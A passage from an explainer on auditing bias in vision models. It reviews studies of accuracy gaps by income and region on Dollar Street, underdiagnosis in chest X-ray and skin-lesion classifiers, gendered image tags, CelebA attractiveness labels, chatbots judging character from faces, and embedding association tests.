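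The six systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate on photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on those from homes with incomes above $3,500, adjusted for local prices. They were about 15 points less accurate on photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than on photographs from the United States. All six labelled soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month as "food". Their labels for soap in a British home included "sink", "toiletry" and "soap dispenser".

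DeVries and colleagues point to the training pictures as an explanation. Three widely used collections, ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages, contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to the populations of those regions. The people who built the collections usually searched the web in English. Searching in Hindi for weddings or spices, for example, returns visibly different pictures.

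Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, looked for the visual differences that cause the errors. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same object and marked what set each one apart, from a list of 16 traits such as pose, colour and lighting. The researchers then calculated how strongly each trait went together with mistakes:

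error ratio = (share of mistakes with the trait − share of all photographs with the trait) / share of all photographs with the trait

CLIP's accuracy was 25.7 percentage points lower on photographs from low-income homes than on those from high-income homes. The traits most closely tied to the drop were unusual texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting. Annotators marked unusual texture on 10.2 percent of the low-income photographs and 2.0 percent of the high-income ones. Image resolution made almost no difference.

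The "typical" pictures were those that an existing classifier had recognised with the most confidence. An unusual texture is therefore partly one that classifiers handle badly, so a link with mistakes is to be expected. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a model trained to rely less on texture was 4.1 points more accurate on the low-income photographs that annotators had marked for texture. Texture still causes only a small part of the gap, because these are a tenth of the low-income photographs and the gain on them adds about 0.4 points to accuracy on low-income photographs overall.

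Some of the gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street labels photographs by an object's purpose in the home, so "refrigerator" can mean a clay pot that keeps food cool. A classifier that answers "pot" has identified the object correctly but is marked wrong. Annotators in the study by Gustafson and colleagues disputed 18 percent of the labels. When the researchers showed the disputed photographs to more people, they also rejected the label about half the time, whether or not they came from the region in the photograph.

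Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, put the average mismatch at 38 percent of a topic's photographs. They used AI models to name the objects and judge the mismatches, so the figure includes some of the models' mistakes. They then replaced the object names with descriptions of function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for a topic that includes both beds and straw mats. This narrowed CLIP's gap between rich and poor homes by a median of 6 percentage points. Wrong or narrow labels therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The size of the gap also depends on how an auditor samples the photographs.

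### Meta's three indicators

The Meta protocol whose list of harmful labels came up earlier also uses Dollar Street. In it, Goyal and colleagues propose three indicators so that researchers can run the same tests on any model that turns pictures into embeddings. The first counts harmful labels on pictures of people, and the second measures accuracy on Dollar Street by income and region. The third doesn't require the model to produce labels. It compares embeddings to find the faces in a second collection that are most similar to a photographed face, then measures what share of them have the same gender as the person in the photograph.

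The income test calculates accuracy for each home and then averages over homes, because photographs from one home tend to look alike. This leaves 289 homes, 62 of them in the low-income group. Of those 62, 37 are in Africa and none are in Europe, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of poverty from that of region.

In 2022 they used the indicators to compare three ways of training. Supervised models learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. Weakly supervised models learned to predict the hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. Self-supervised models learned without labels by comparing different crops of pictures from either ImageNet or up to a billion random Instagram posts.

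On Dollar Street, accuracy was about 25 points lower in low-income homes than in high-income ones, and about 20 points lower in Africa than in Europe. The self-supervised model trained on a billion Instagram pictures did best in every group, and its relative improvement over the supervised model was largest in poor homes. A larger relative improvement can still leave the gap unchanged. If accuracy rises from 40 to 48 percent in poor homes and from 65 to 73 percent in rich ones, the relative gain is 20 percent in poor homes and about 12 percent in rich ones, but the gap stays at 25 points.

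More data helped, with a large improvement between 32 million and a billion pictures. At roughly equal size, though, ImageNet gave better results than Instagram, so the improvement came mostly from the number of Instagram pictures.

The results for harmful labels depended on the test photographs. On Casual Conversations, which shows faces close up, self-supervised models produced the fewest harmful labels. On OpenImages MIAP, which has more varied scenes, models trained on Instagram were among the worst, whatever the training method. An auditor who used only Casual Conversations could have credited self-supervised training with an advantage that disappears on OpenImages MIAP.

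In the face search, the supervised model's precision was 25 points lower for women than for men. The self-supervised Instagram model's precision was about 95 percent for men of both skin groups and for lighter-skinned women, but still about 10 points lower for darker-skinned women. This model was not trained to recognise gender, yet it did worst on the same group as the commercial gender classifiers of 2017.

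### Have larger models closed the geographic gap?

Tests published in 2025 suggest that larger models and more data have raised accuracy on photographs from poor homes without closing the gap with rich homes. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the most detailed figures in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained models of three sizes on 1, 10 or 100 billion image-text pairs. All the models received the same amount of training, so training on less data meant repeating the same pairs more often. The table shows the percentage of Dollar Street photographs that the models labelled correctly in the poorest and richest of four income groups.

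| Model and training data | Income up to $200 | Income above $1,998 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 1 billion | 29.4 | 62.0 | 32.5 |
| Smallest, 100 billion | 32.0 | 61.0 | 29.0 |
| Middle, 1 billion | 33.7 | 63.4 | 29.7 |
| Middle, 100 billion | 33.7 | 64.1 | 30.4 |
| Largest, 1 billion | 32.3 | 64.5 | 32.2 |
| Largest, 100 billion | 34.1 | 66.1 | 32.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on 100 billion examples reduces the disparity, but on Dollar Street it shrank only for the smallest model, partly because that model became less accurate in rich homes. With 100 billion examples, the largest model was 2 points more accurate than the smallest in the poorest homes and 5 points more accurate in the richest.

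Other new models show modest improvement at best. *SigLIP 2* (2025), on Google's family of models that match images with text, reports gaps of 28 to 33 points between income groups. The larger models tend to have smaller gaps, but at the same size and resolution, the gap narrowed by at most about 2 points from the previous version. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the largest model in Meta's series performed 23 percent worse in the low-income group than in the highest. The relative difference between Europe and Africa fell from more than 17 percent in the previous version to just over 14 percent.

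The gap looks much smaller on GeoDE, another collection of photographs of objects from around the world. The largest model that Wang and colleagues trained on 100 billion examples correctly classified 93.6 percent of GeoDE's African photographs and 96.3 percent of its European ones. GeoDE has only 40 kinds of object, and nearly all of them are easy for the models to recognize. It also groups photographs by region, which can hide differences between rich and poor homes within a region.

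Developers often use a model such as CLIP to discard web pictures that do not seem to match their captions, which makes these gaps worse. When Wang and colleagues did this, scores rose on standard tests built mostly from Western pictures but fell on tests of cultural diversity. A filter that recognizes some objects poorly tends to discard the pictures from which a new model could learn them.

These results don't settle how well the much larger general-purpose models of 2026 would do. But the 2025 models improved greatly on standard tests while the income gap stayed near 30 points, so a high score on a standard test is poor evidence that a model works as well in poor homes as in richer ones.

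### Chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on large public collections of X-rays from US hospitals. They counted a patient as underdiagnosed if the X-ray was labeled with a disease but the classifier output "no finding". If a hospital used such a classifier to decide which patients to see first, that patient might wait longer.

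Underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often even more common in people who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The results for race and insurance come from a single Boston hospital's collection, because the study's other collections did not include this information.

A year later, *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) provided a possible explanation by showing that classifiers can tell a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. The classifiers' area under the curve (AUC) was 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and from the mix of diseases 0.61. The classifiers still worked on images blurred or filtered until a person could hardly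 make anything out.

This shows that the information is in the image, but not that a disease classifier uses it. In *Algorithmic Encoding of Protected Characteristics in Chest X-ray Disease Detection Models*, Glocker and colleagues (2023) resampled the test set so that the groups had similar age profiles and disease rates. The differences in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear, so part of the apparent racial gap came from the makeup of the original test set.

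In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models whose embeddings revealed the most about a patient's race, sex or age also tended to have the largest gaps in error rates. Training methods that removed this information reduced the gaps at the hospital that supplied the training images, but often not at other hospitals. Lotter (2024) found that part of the information about race in an X-ray comes from how staff take and process the image, and that correcting for this reduced underdiagnosis bias.

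On this evidence, classifiers probably use traces of race as a shortcut, but these traces explain only some of the gap. Medical classifiers are also known to take other shortcuts. Gustafson and colleagues mention models for diagnosing COVID-19 that relied on the font a hospital used on its images.

### Skin lesions

Skin tone has a more direct effect on photographs of skin, because the same disease can look different on light and dark skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of biopsied lesions. They matched the patients with the lightest and darkest skin by type of diagnosis, age and sex, so that differences in these factors would not create a gap.

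DeepDerm, one of the three classifiers tested, caught 69 percent of the cancers on the lightest skin and 23 percent on the darkest. ModelDerm, another of the three, caught 41 and 12 percent. Dermatologists who judged the same photographs also did worse on dark skin, which matters because dermatologists' judgements often serve as the correct answers in training data. After further training on the new photographs, the classifiers performed about equally well on light and dark skin, which suggests that a lack of suitable examples had caused much of the gap.

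### Group labels and correct answers

The fields differ in how they group people and where they get the correct answer.

| Subject of the audit | Group label | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual-content filters | Gender, skin tone and age as perceived by annotators | The auditors' assumption that every picture is safe |
| Household objects | Income and location of the home | The topic under which the photograph was filed |
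| Chest X-rays | Sex, age, race and insurance from patient records | Software that extracts diseases from radiologists' reports |
| Skin lesions | Skin type as judged by dermatologists | Biopsy |

A biopsy is the most reliable of these answers because it does not depend on how anyone interprets the photograph, but the test then includes only lesions that a doctor found suspicious enough to remove. The answers for X-rays are less certain because radiologists sometimes express doubt, and the auditor must decide how to count it. For example, *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026), which covers 44 chest X-ray models, treats diseases marked "uncertain" in one collection as absent.

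Errors in the labels used to score a classifier can exaggerate a gap or hide it. On Dollar Street they exaggerate the gap, because a classifier is marked wrong for correctly naming a clay pot. Labels taken from X-ray reports can hide a gap. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group, a classifier trained on their reports will learn to overlook it too, and an audit that uses the same reports will count those misses as correct.

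## Can a label be correct and still biased?

Correct labels can still be biased, because a tagging service returns only a few of the labels that fit a picture, and its selection can differ between groups. The best-known audit of this found that a commercial tagger gave congresswomen more labels about their looks and congressmen more labels about work. Other labels, such as "attractive" and "trustworthy", can't be judged correct or incorrect, so an auditor has to study which faces receive them instead of counting errors.

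### Portraits of Congress

In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) ran the official portraits of members of the US Congress through image recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI later repeated the test on CLIP. The portraits are about as uniform as real photographs get, since everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera, usually against a plain background.

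Most of the analysis concerns Google Cloud Vision. The researchers sorted its labels into categories and estimated how many of each a portrait would receive, controlling for the member's party, race and age. Women received an estimated 5.3 labels about physical traits and the body, compared with 1.8 for men, and 3 labels about occupation, compared with 4.7 for men. Google's labels for Senator Steve Daines included "official" and "businessperson", while those for Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard included "black hair" and "television presenter". "Television presenter" was the only occupation that the service gave to women more often than to men.

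Schwemmer and colleagues tested whether Google's labels were right by hiring crowd workers to check 9,250 pictures that the members had posted on Twitter. Each worker saw a picture with five possible labels, some that Google had given it and some taken from other pictures, and ticked the ones that applied. The workers usually ticked Google's labels and left the others blank. They also agreed more often with labels that had a higher confidence score.

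This check included only labels with a confidence of at least 0.75, and it did not cover the portraits, which produced the threefold difference. Some of the portrait labels were wrong. Google labelled adult women "girl", and Amazon used "teen" and "kid", though the youngest member was 34. Microsoft's labels for women included "cake" and "kitchen" where the portrait showed neither.

### A tagger that makes no false claims

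An invented example shows how the gap could remain even if every label were true. Suppose an auditor has portraits of 100 women and 100 men. Everyone pictured is a smiling politician with visible hair and a jacket, so four labels are true of every portrait. The tagger returns two labels per portrait. The table shows how many portraits in each group receive each label.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
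| "Politician" | 20 | 80 |
| "Jacket" | 30 | 70 |
| "Hair" | 80 | 20 |
| "Smile" | 70 | 30 |
| All labels | 200 | 200 |

Every label the tagger returns is correct, so its precision is 100 percent for both groups. It returns 200 of the 400 true labels for each group, so the overall true positive rate is 50 percent for both. The tagger would also score 100 percent on the household objects test described earlier, which accepted a system's answer if any of its top five labels matched. Yet it mentions hair for four times as many women as men, and jobs for four times as many men as women.

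An auditor could expose the gap by comparing true positive rates one label at a time. But this requires a record of every label that applies to each picture, and test collections seldom include one because so many labels can be true of a single photograph.

Schwemmer and colleagues got around this by counting a few features by hand. Google gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and almost none of the men, but women were only about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. It gave the label "smile" to more than 90 percent of the women and less than 25 percent of the men, although by the researchers' count, 91 percent of the women and 86 percent of the men were smiling. The researchers trust this second comparison less because many expressions were borderline.

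They call such a gap "bias in content" and define it as a difference in how often two groups receive a label when their pictures have the same content. This is one of several rival standards of fairness. They distinguish bias in content from "bias in identification", which is an ordinary error. Google's service detected a woman in 75.5 percent of the women's portraits and a man in 85.8 percent of the men's. On the Twitter pictures, it detected 25.8 percent of the women and 45.3 percent of the men that crowd workers saw.

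The hair count is better evidence of biased selection than the threefold difference in physical labels. Some of that difference reflects how the people looked, since several of the women had long hair and none of the men did. Hair colour might also have differed, for example if more of the men had gone grey, though the researchers did not count it. But such differences can hardly explain why the service mentioned a hairstyle for so many women and so few men.

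### How people describe the same faces

Clothes and hairstyles still varied in the Congress portraits. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (*Social B(eye)as*, 2019) removed most of the variation in clothing by using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which was made for psychological research. Everyone in it wears the same grey T-shirt in front of a white background, and the researchers chose only portraits with neutral expressions. In October 2018 they collected tags for each portrait from six commercial services. They also paid crowd workers in India and the United States to describe each portrait in ten words or short phrases.

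The table shows how many different tags each source used, in total and on four subjects. "Race" includes ethnicity, nationality and religion, and "judgement" covers opinions such as "beautiful" or "normal".

| | All tags | Race | Judgement | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarifai | 95 | 1 | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| Google | 48 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Imagga | 54 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
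| Microsoft | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Workers in India | 1,626 | 135 | 158 | 127 | 129 |
| Workers in the US | 1,567 | 86 | 100 | 98 | 146 |

The workers used more words than the services because more than 100 people in each country typed whatever they liked, so shares are more informative than counts. Between 5 and 8 percent of the workers' tags were about race. At that rate, the six services would have had roughly 20 to 30 such tags among their 375, but they had one. The companies had probably decided not to offer labels about race.

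The six services handled judgements of looks and character differently. For one woman's portrait, Microsoft's tags included "man" and "donut", which an ordinary audit would count as errors. Clarifai's included "cute" and "friendly", and Imagga's included "sexy", which are much harder to mark right or wrong. Google's service was about ten times as likely to use a tag about gender, age or origin for a man as for a woman, while Amazon's used such tags much more often for women. A companion paper on the six services, *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019), warns that services that interpret images more may treat people less fairly, because they misuse gendered tags.

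Human descriptions are a poor standard of neutrality, though. American workers described the same woman as a "pretty girl", and workers in both countries used a few tags that the researchers classed as racist or sexist. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues point out in *How Do We Talk About Other People?* that developers build major training collections such as MSCOCO from crowd workers' descriptions, which can contain stereotypes. A tagger could therefore match human descriptions closely because it has learned the same stereotypes.

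### How a true tag can do harm

Katzman and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing image tagging from object recognition. An object recogniser should find everything in the picture, as a self-driving car must find every obstacle, whereas a tagger produces tags for people to read and should pick out what matters. If it regularly picks out men's professions and women's looks, the tags suggest that profession is what matters about men and looks are what matter about women, even if every tag is correct.

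All four harms in their taxonomy can occur without a false tag. A gender tag can match how the person identifies and still reinforce the belief that gender is visible and binary. An accurate tag can contribute to a stereotype, as in the Congress portraits. A service can demean a group by tagging its members "beautiful" less often than members of other groups. The tags "people", "walking" and "street" are accurate for a picture of suffragists on a march, but they erase the reason the women were marching.

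Katzman and colleagues are also concerned that services sort people into groups by appearance without their knowledge or consent, and take away each person's chance to say who they are.

### "Attractive" in CelebA

Researchers widely use CelebA, a collection of 202,599 pictures of celebrities, to train and test face classifiers. Each picture has yes-or-no answers for 40 attributes, including "Smiling", "Young", "Male" and "Attractive". Little is known about who gave the answers. A classifier that accurately predicts the "Attractive" label has only learned the annotators' taste.

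Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, examined what that taste consists of. They first grouped the other 39 attributes by how often they appear together. For each pair they calculated the correlation r and turned it into a distance:

distance = (1 − r) / 2

Two attributes have a distance of 0 if they always appear together, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. The method, hierarchical clustering, starts with each attribute in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between them. Park and He settled on seven groups. The largest has 16 attributes, including "Young", "Smiling", "Heavy Makeup" and "Wearing Lipstick". The second largest has 14, including "Gray Hair", "Double Chin", "Mustache", "Wearing Necktie" and "Male". The rest have one to three attributes each.

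They then assigned each picture to the group with the largest share of attributes present in the picture. A face with 8 of the 16 youthful attributes and 3 of the 14 ageing ones has shares of 50 and 21 percent, so it goes into the youthful group. This rule favours small groups. "Wearing Hat" is the only attribute in its group, so a picture with a hat has a share of 100 percent for that group, whatever its other attributes.

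Women received the "Attractive" label more often than men in six of the seven groups. An auditor who compared only these rates might conclude that the annotators had favoured women. Park and He instead used a logistic regression to test whether moving from one group to another changed the rate by the same amount for both sexes. For the youthful and ageing groups, their equation reduces to

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.08 − 3.85A − 2.01M + 2.57(A × M)

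Here p is the probability of the label, A is 1 for the ageing group and 0 for the youthful one, and M is 1 for men and 0 for women. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The last term is the interaction, which counts only for men in the ageing group. Without it, ageing would lower the log odds by 3.85 for everybody. With it, the drop is 3.85 for women but only 1.28 for men. Converted back into percentages of pictures labelled "Attractive", the results are:

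| | Youthful group | Ageing group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.7 | 5.9 |
| Men | 28.4 | 9.9 |

The drop from the youthful group to the ageing group is larger for women partly because their rate started higher, but it is also larger in proportion. Men's rate in the ageing group is about a third of their rate in the youthful group, while women's is about a twelfth of theirs.

The weak point is the small number of women in the ageing group. The published coefficients and their margins of error imply about 119, of whom about seven had the label. These women have a combination of features that is unusual in the collection, and some may be men whom the annotators marked as women by mistake. Park and He repeated the clustering without the "Male" attribute and found a similar pattern, but only 255 of the 21,030 pictures in the new ageing group showed women. They present the result as a sign of a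 double standard in the labels, not as proof that annotators would judge a man and a woman with the same features differently.

The larger groups of women give less dramatic results. Whether hats affected women more than men depends on the scale. Hats lowered the log odds more for women, but in percentages both sexes kept just under half of their rate in the youthful group.

A separate analysis provides better support because it used every picture, not just 119 unusual ones. Park and He trained one model to predict "Attractive" for women and another for men, then estimated how much each attribute contributed to the predictions. "Chubby" lowered the score for women but made little difference for men or slightly raised it. "Smiling" generally raised the score for women and lowered it for men. These are associations, since attributes tend to occur together.

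Chatbots can also rate how attractive a face is. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which the four ranked faces well by beauty but gave higher ratings than people did. Human opinion is the only available reference here, so "overrate" can only mean that the chatbots' ratings were higher than those of the people in the study.

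### Character and crime from a face

A judgement of character can do more damage, for instance if an employer relies on it. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) tested whether chatbots make such judgements from a face alone. They used computer-generated faces from earlier psychological research. Researchers had made versions of each of ten faces with more or less of the features that people associate with competence, and had done the same for trustworthiness. The chatbot saw two versions of a face and had to choose, for example, the more competent person. The "expected" choice was the one people tend to make, and guessing would produce it half the time.

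GPT-4o made the expected choice in 87.8 percent of 600 trials on competence and 72.7 percent of 600 trials on trustworthiness. Lehr and colleagues then asked the model which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, be arrested for human trafficking or run a Ponzi scheme. GPT-4o chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 68.7 percent of 540 trials. The rate was 91.1 percent for the most different pairs and 52.8 percent, no better than chance, for the most similar ones.

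These figures do not show how often GPT-4o would agree to answer such a question, because the researchers tried a larger set of accusations and dropped those the model refused to judge. A forced choice can also turn a faint preference into a lopsided result. But when the researchers asked for separate competence ratings on a nine-point scale, using three of the ten faces, the ratings still rose steadily with the altered features.

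The other models tested were no more cautious. The table shows the percentage of expected choices for competence and for three decisions: whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to fund, and who should manage a retirement portfolio.

| | Competence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0 | 89.4 |

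Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would make the expected choice on competence about 63 percent of the time, and suggest that GPT-4o exaggerates the human bias. This is uncertain because they calculated the human figure from ratings by many people, who disagree with one another, whereas one model gives much the same answer each time. A model whose judgments matched the human average could still look more extreme than a crowd because it is more consistent.

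The experiment compares versions of the same face, so it shows bias against people with certain features but does not establish bias against women or any ethnic group. If those features are more common in some groups, a gap between groups would follow, but the study did not test this.

Some researchers claim that faces carry useful information about character. Knowledge at Wharton describes a model that inferred five personality traits from photographs of people in an MBA sample, which the researchers then matched with salaries and job titles. The people in that sample had not taken personality tests, although the researchers had validated the model on other data. Even a firm link between the inferred traits and salary would not show that a face reveals character, because employers may prefer certain faces. The faces in the chatbot experiment were not those of real people, so no answer about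 who was the killer could have been true.

Image generators raise a related concern. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) reports that they often, but not consistently, followed requests to transform pictures of people according to sensitive traits, including criminality.

### Is the system only describing the picture?

A company could reply that its tagger labels what is in the picture and cannot be blamed for the content. This is partly right, because no congressman had long hair, so a tagger should not use that label equally often for both sexes. Katzman and colleagues also warn against forcing equal tags on pictures of Black and white football players, for example, because doing so can deny that race has affected the players' lives.

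But the reply holds only if the picture determines the tags. In the Congress portraits, nearly everyone had visible hair and the service tagged hairstyles mainly for women, so the difference came from the service. Companies can also leave out some kinds of label. Amazon and Microsoft used no tags for judgement, personality or emotion on the 597 portraits, while Clarifai used 35. The reply is weakest for labels such as "trustworthy", because a photograph does not show the trait they are meant to describe.

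The public does not judge fairness by accuracy alone either. In *What makes an image tagger fair?*, a 2019 experiment, participants chose the fairer of two sets of tags for a photo on a dating site. They often gave accuracy and objectivity as reasons, but they generally preferred tags written by people to those from a commercial service, except when the photo showed an "attractive" white person.

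A skewed selection can also mislead people who use the tags as data. Google's service put the tag "girl" on about 5 percent of the pictures that congresswomen tweeted and 1.5 percent of those that congressmen tweeted. The service also called adult congresswomen "girl", so the women may just have posted more pictures of themselves. A political scientist who didn't know this might conclude that they posted more pictures of children.

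The effect of such labels on people who merely see them is less certain. Park and He cite image-search experiments in which viewers found stereotypical results unpleasant but did not show the expected immediate change in beliefs or behaviour.

The right remedy depends on who will use the tags. Removing gender labels from a social media service avoids misgendering people, and most users lose little because they can see the picture. Blind users, however, often rely on automatic tags to learn what a picture shows. Katzman and colleagues suggest that developers of a service for blind users might reasonably accept some wrong labels so that the tags leave less out.

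## Can bias be measured inside a model, before it assigns any label?

An auditor who can read a model's embeddings can measure bias before the model assigns any label, for example by testing whether pictures of men lie closer to pictures of offices than pictures of women do. Meta's face-search indicator, described earlier, also works on embeddings. Such tests suit models that produce no labels. But an association in the embeddings does not by itself show that a model will label anybody's photograph wrongly or unfairly. How well it predicts such labels depends largely on whether somebody trains the model further before using it.

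### The Image Embedding Association Test

The standard test comes from *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2020), in which Steed and Caliskan adapted the Implicit Association Test. Psychologists use that test to time how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories. People who associate flowers with pleasant things sort faster when the two share a category. A model has no comparable reaction time, so Steed and Caliskan compare embeddings instead.

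The test needs four sets of pictures. Two are target sets, X and Y, such as pictures of men and pictures of women. The other two are attribute sets, A and B, such as pictures about careers and pictures about family life.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two short embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Each target picture w gets a score:

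s(w) = mean similarity of w to A − mean similarity of w to B

The effect size compares the scores of the two target sets:

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means that X leans towards A more than Y does. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The auditor then uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the result. The auditor pools the target pictures, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and adds up the scores in each set. The p-value is the share of divisions in which the first set's total exceeds the second's by more than it does in the original division.

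Here is an invented example with three pictures in each target set.

| | Mean similarity to office pictures | Mean similarity to home pictures | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Man 2 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Man 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Woman 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Woman 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Woman 3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.04 |

The men's mean score is 0.07 and the women's is −0.01. The standard deviation of all six scores is 0.061, so d = 0.08 / 0.061, or about 1.3. There are 20 ways to divide six pictures into a first and a second set of three. Only one, which swaps Man 3 and Woman 1, gives a larger difference than the real division, so p is 1/20, or 0.05.

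If all six scores were ten times smaller, d and p would not change. A large effect size therefore means the two groups' scores overlap little, but the underlying similarities may differ only slightly.

### What the test found in models trained without labels

Steed and Caliskan tested two models from 2020 that were trained on ImageNet's pictures without their labels. iGPT learned by predicting the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 by matching altered copies of the same picture. They reproduced 15 tests from psychology and counted a result as significant if p was below 0.1. In eight of the tests, at least one model had a significant association in the direction they expected people to show. The table shows some of the effect sizes, with p-values in brackets.

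| Target sets | Attribute sets | Pictures per target set | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Men, women | Career, family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
| Men, women | Science, liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| White people, Black people | Tools, weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |
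| Thin people, fat people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
| Young people, old people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 6 | 0.42 (0.24) | 0.59 (0.16) |
| European Americans, African Americans | Pleasant, unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |

A threshold of 0.1 is lenient. With 15 tests on two models, chance alone would produce about three significant results, but there were 13.

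The seven tests with null results covered age, disability, sexuality, religion, race, and stereotypes of Asian Americans and Native Americans as foreign. All seven had fewer than ten pictures per group, so they could easily have missed a real association. When Steed and Caliskan later compared 40 pictures of White people with 40 of Black people, iGPT's embeddings associated White people with pleasantness, with an effect size of 1.16 and a p-value below 0.001. The sign may have changed because the later comparison also used different pictures.

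The models probably picked up these associations from the way people appear in web pictures. The "pleasant" set included pictures for the word "wedding". If White people appear at weddings more often in ImageNet, a model could learn to place pictures of them closer to pleasant ones without any race labels. Steed and Caliskan did not test this by changing the training pictures.

The result also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. The effect sizes for iGPT come from the 20th of its 48 layers, near where its embeddings work best for recognising objects. Embeddings from the end of the network showed very little significant bias. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) also treats the choice of layer as crucial, and notes that the 15 tests omit other biases, such as political ones.

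### Replacing one set of pictures

The test measures only the difference between the two groups. In the invented example, the effect could come from men being close to offices, from women being close to homes, or from both. If the women were replaced by three others with scores of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09, d would turn negative even though the men's scores stayed the same.

This happened in Steed and Caliskan's tests of iGPT, which used 20 pictures per group. Compared with White women, White men were associated more with careers, with an effect size of 0.97. Compared with Black men, they were associated more with family, with an effect size of −0.89, where a positive value means a stronger association with careers. Both results were statistically significant. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could report that the model associates White men with careers or with family, depending on which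 test it was.

Replacing an attribute set can have the same effect. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) compared pictures of men and women with pictures of objects. One version of the ResNet50 model associated pictures of men with cars over fashion items more strongly than it did pictures of women, with a score of 0.372. When surfboards replaced cars, the score was −0.249.

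Using pictures instead of words can change the result of such a test. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 such tests on 131 CLIP models. On average, the models associated older people more closely with pleasantness when all four sets were pictures, and younger people when all four were words. Names and words for old people carry different associations from photographs of them, so the two versions do not measure quite the same thing. The choice of training dataset predicted the effect sizes better than the model's size or design did.

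### Reading gender from a model's layers

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on a model's internal numbers to predict something about the input, such as the gender of the person pictured. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Similarly, the traces of race in chest X-rays did not prove that a disease classifier relied on them.

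Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, trained a probe on 200 pictures in which the person's gender was clear. It identified gender correctly 97 percent of the time at an early layer and 94.5 percent at a later one. They were mainly interested in pictures where gender is not visible, such as a faceless figure in work clothes. They used an image generator to make 60 of these for each of 15 occupations and ran them through four small vision-language models.

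Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when the researchers asked what the person was doing. When they asked the models to guess "male" or "female", most answers were "male". The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model called male.

| | Women in the US occupation (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
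| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

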